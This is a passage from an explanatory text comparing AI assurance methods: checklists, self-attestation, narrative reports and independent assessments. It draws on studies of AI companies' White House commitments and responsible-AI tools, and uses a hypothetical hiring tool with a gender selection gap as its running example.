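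The Western Australian Government's *AI Assurance Framework* gives its reviewers less power. Projects that meet certain thresholds, such as a total cost above $5 million, go to an expert board. The board's advice isn't binding, and projects can continue during the review.

In both places, the process could easily miss the hiring tool. The Australian Capital Territory exempts the standard use of AI features in commercial products, so a department that bought the tool and used it unmodified might not have to fill in the form. In Western Australia, the tool would probably cost far less than the $5 million threshold, even though a cheap tool can reject as many applicants as an expensive one.

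#### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public information to try to find out.

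The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and didn't use leaks or news reports. Two researchers scored every combination separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

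The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 0% in the text and 100% in the figures. In either case, at least 10 of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

The scores measure how much evidence of compliance the public can find, and most of these companies had little. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Apple, for example, could have done a great deal that it never mentioned.

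Some of the high scores also come from commitments that didn't apply to the company. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they generate neither. Each of those companies received four points for this commitment, the same as Apple's total across all commitments. AI Verify's "N/A" answers can hide problems, but they keep such cases separate.

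The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6%. If both awarded points at about the final average rate, that is a kappa of roughly 0.5. Agreement was 89.4% in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method Wang and colleagues adapted. They partly attribute the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which include phrases such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". If two researchers with a rubric can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the public can learn very little from the company's own statement that it has.

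They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also recommend that commitments fit each company's role and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. The 2026 White House accord adds an external auditor, but each company still sets up its own controls.

Signing a self-attestation costs almost nothing compared with doing the work behind it, so a careless company can make the same statement as an honest one for much less. Self-attestation therefore works best when the requirement is specific and a customer or regulator can easily discover a false statement. For example, "We tested version 2.1 at the default cut-off" is much more specific and easier to check than "our tool is fair".

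### Narrative reports

A company usually chooses what goes into a narrative report, so it can describe its committees, principles and successful projects at length and leave out a test that went badly. The company makes its judgement calls before writing the report, and readers learn about them only if it explains them.

The Hiroshima reports are more structured. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, with 11 commitments on subjects such as managing risks and reporting publicly on systems. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Companies volunteer to take part and answer a common set of questions in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

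Fixed questions make it harder for a company to avoid a subject unnoticed. A reader can compare one company's detailed description of how outsiders test its models with another's two vague sentences. But the framework has no pass mark and doesn't require an outside assessor to check the answers, so a well-written report could easily make a company look more responsible than one with better safeguards.

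#### Three claims a reader might try to verify

Several companies published accounts of how they had kept their White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues compared some of the companies' claims with the available evidence.

Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. A reader can verify that the material exists. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for it under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they took to mean sharing more than the public already gets. The company and the researchers agree on the facts but interpret the commitment differently.

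Salesforce gave itself credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Readers can verify that the programme exists, but the researchers gave no point because Salesforce didn't specify whether the programme covered its AI systems, which it could have clarified in one more sentence.

Another company account included the claim that "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". The claim doesn't name a safeguard, and it is hard to think of anything a reader could discover that would disprove it. A claim such as "40 employees can copy our model weights, and an outside firm checked the list in March" would be much more useful because evidence could show it to be false.

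Even an exact claim can leave out what a reader most needs, such as the doubts Anthropic expressed only in the private version of its August risk report.

#### The case for prose

Defenders of narrative reports can reply that prose conveys context and reasons that scores lose. In an example from the White House study, Meta scored 1 for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. A paragraph could explain both facts, and how the company weighs children's safety against the privacy of everyone's messages. Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no indicators may leave out valuable information.

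The hiring tool's ratio of 0.82 also doesn't show why the vendor tested applications for customer-service jobs, or what the vendor tried when an earlier version did worse. An employer hiring warehouse staff might learn more from two honest pages about those decisions than from the ratio.

This is a good argument for prose, but a weaker one for letting the company choose what to write about. Ruth Calder's judgement record is also mostly prose, but it is more useful than a typical company report because its fixed entries required her to include the evidence against her decision and a colleague's dissent. A scheme could ask vendors for a narrative with the same fixed entries.

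Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments lists each commitment the company has made, including overlapping ones from different governments, and the actions Anthropic thinks fulfil it. Readers who disagree can therefore identify the specific action they dispute. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, but point out that it doesn't establish that Anthropic has met any particular standard.

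A narrative report costs more than a checklist, because several people have to write it and lawyers will probably want to read it. It is still much cheaper than an assessment. It also puts the company's account on record, so journalists, researchers and customers can later compare it with what the company did.

### Whether any of these methods work

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, including questionnaires, software and templates for documentation. They looked for any sign that the creators had checked whether a tool was usable or effective. They found one for 82 tools, or 36.3%, which leaves nearly two-thirds with no such evidence. (The paper puts the remainder at 151 tools, but 226 minus 82 is 144.)

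The test was easy to pass, because a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code counted as validation. The 82 tools that passed include the fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues, which practitioners helped design but nobody had shown to make a product fairer. Probably far fewer than 82 tools, therefore, have good evidence of effectiveness.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the exact figure. The review covers checks that creators made before publication, so it could miss later tests by other people. Two of the researchers separately labelled a small part of the collection to check their agreement, then divided up the rest. They report high agreement on which stages and roles a tool addresses, but give no agreement figure for whether it had been validated.

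The tools mostly help people who build AI. Of the 82 with some validation, 78% address the work of developers, and fewer than 10% address the communities that the systems affect, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

The evidence for assurance schemes is not much better. The same two researchers led the review and the work on the maturity matrix, and their pilots and expert interviews were only exploratory. Kim and colleagues would want researchers to test the framework properly by assigning it at random and checking whether the systems assessed with it improved more than others.

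No such study of an AI assurance scheme seems to exist. The best evidence comes from the pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. That supports having an independent assessor, but it doesn't show that any particular AI scheme produces fairer tools. Direct comparisons between methods are also scarce. Yu, who compared two health care assurance instruments, including one from the Coalition for Health AI, notes that few studies have compared such instruments using a standard rubric.

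The Ontario results are a warning for assurance schemes too. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations could use assurance for "performative compliance", going through the process mainly to be seen doing so. The number of certificates a scheme issues doesn't show whether this is happening, just as the number of checklists a hospital completes doesn't show how well staff used them.

### One claim in four forms

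Suppose the vendor wants to tell employers that "the applicant-selection tool does not disadvantage women". The table shows how this claim might appear in each form. The wording is invented, and the last row uses Calder's assessment.

| Form | What the employer might read | Evidence behind it | What happens to the 5.5-point gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "Tested for bias against women: yes" | A test, which the vendor may not have to attach | The tick hides it | A little staff time |
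| Self-attestation | "We declare that the tool meets our non-discrimination requirements", with a director's signature | The vendor's own file | The vendor decides that it is acceptable, and may not tell the employer why | Preparing the file, and the risk of a penalty if the statement is false |
| Narrative report | "Fairness guides everything we do. In our latest test, the tool passed the four-fifths rule." | Whatever the vendor chooses to include | The vendor can explain it or leave it out | Writing and legal review |
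| Assurance assessment | "Not met. Version 2.1 selected 30% of men and 24.5% of women in the test." | Test output that the assessor recounted, and 100 applications that the assessor reran | Calder explains why it matters, and Osei explains why he disagrees | An assessor's fee, several weeks and access to the tool |

The vendor could produce the first three without lying, because it ran a test, the tool passed the four-fifths rule, and a director could sincerely believe that the gap is too small to matter. An employer who read all three might feel well informed without knowing that the difference was statistically significant.

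Only the assessment shows the employer that two assessors disagreed, and why. The vendor's original claim covers every employer, job and cut-off, so no assessor could honestly confirm it. The assessment replaces it with a narrower claim about a single version in a single test.

#### When a lighter form is enough

A lighter form of assurance is often enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If the vendor sold a tool that only sorted applications by date, a checklist would do. A team that is still designing a product may also get more from a checklist than from an assessor, because there is no finished system to test and the team can still change its plans.

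Self-attestation can be enough when the customer can check the claim. A large employer could accept the vendor's signed statement, compare the rates at which the tool selected men and women in the first few months, and cancel the contract if they were far apart. A small employer with 30 applicants a year couldn't learn much from its own figures, so it needs somebody else's assessment more.

A narrative report suits questions about a company's reasons and priorities, such as why it won't sell its tool to the police. Assessors can't answer these questions with a test, and readers mostly want to know what the company thinks.

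None of the three is enough on its own when a mistake could seriously harm people who had no say in the decision and can't see what happened to them, such as women the hiring tool rejects. Some participants in the study by Kim and colleagues likewise suggested concentrating full assurance on high-risk uses because it takes so much time and money.

#### How the forms combine

The lighter forms can also make an assessment more efficient. The Coalition for Health AI intends its checklist for both self-review and reporting to an independent reviewer. If the hiring vendor had already listed its documents against each criterion, the assessor could spend less time looking for them and more time checking their accuracy.

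A signed statement is useful when an assessor can't easily verify something. The assessor can check the counts in the test output, but can't prove that the vendor didn't discard earlier tests. The scheme could require a director to sign a statement that the vendor has disclosed every test of version 2.1. The statement might be false, but a director would probably think harder before signing it than an engineer would before omitting a test. A short narrative could explain why the vendor chose its applicants and cut-off, so that the assessor can examine its reasons as well as its numbers.

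Combining forms can also mislead buyers. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, offers a certification in the responsible use of AI, and the Coalition for Health AI has published playbooks to help organisations prepare for it. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the certification covers an organisation's governance and doesn't evaluate individual AI products. A hospital could hold the certificate, complete the Coalition's checklist with an internal reviewer, and still use an asthma model that works worse for Black patients. If the hospital displays the certificate beside a description of the model, it should say clearly that the certifiers never tested the model.
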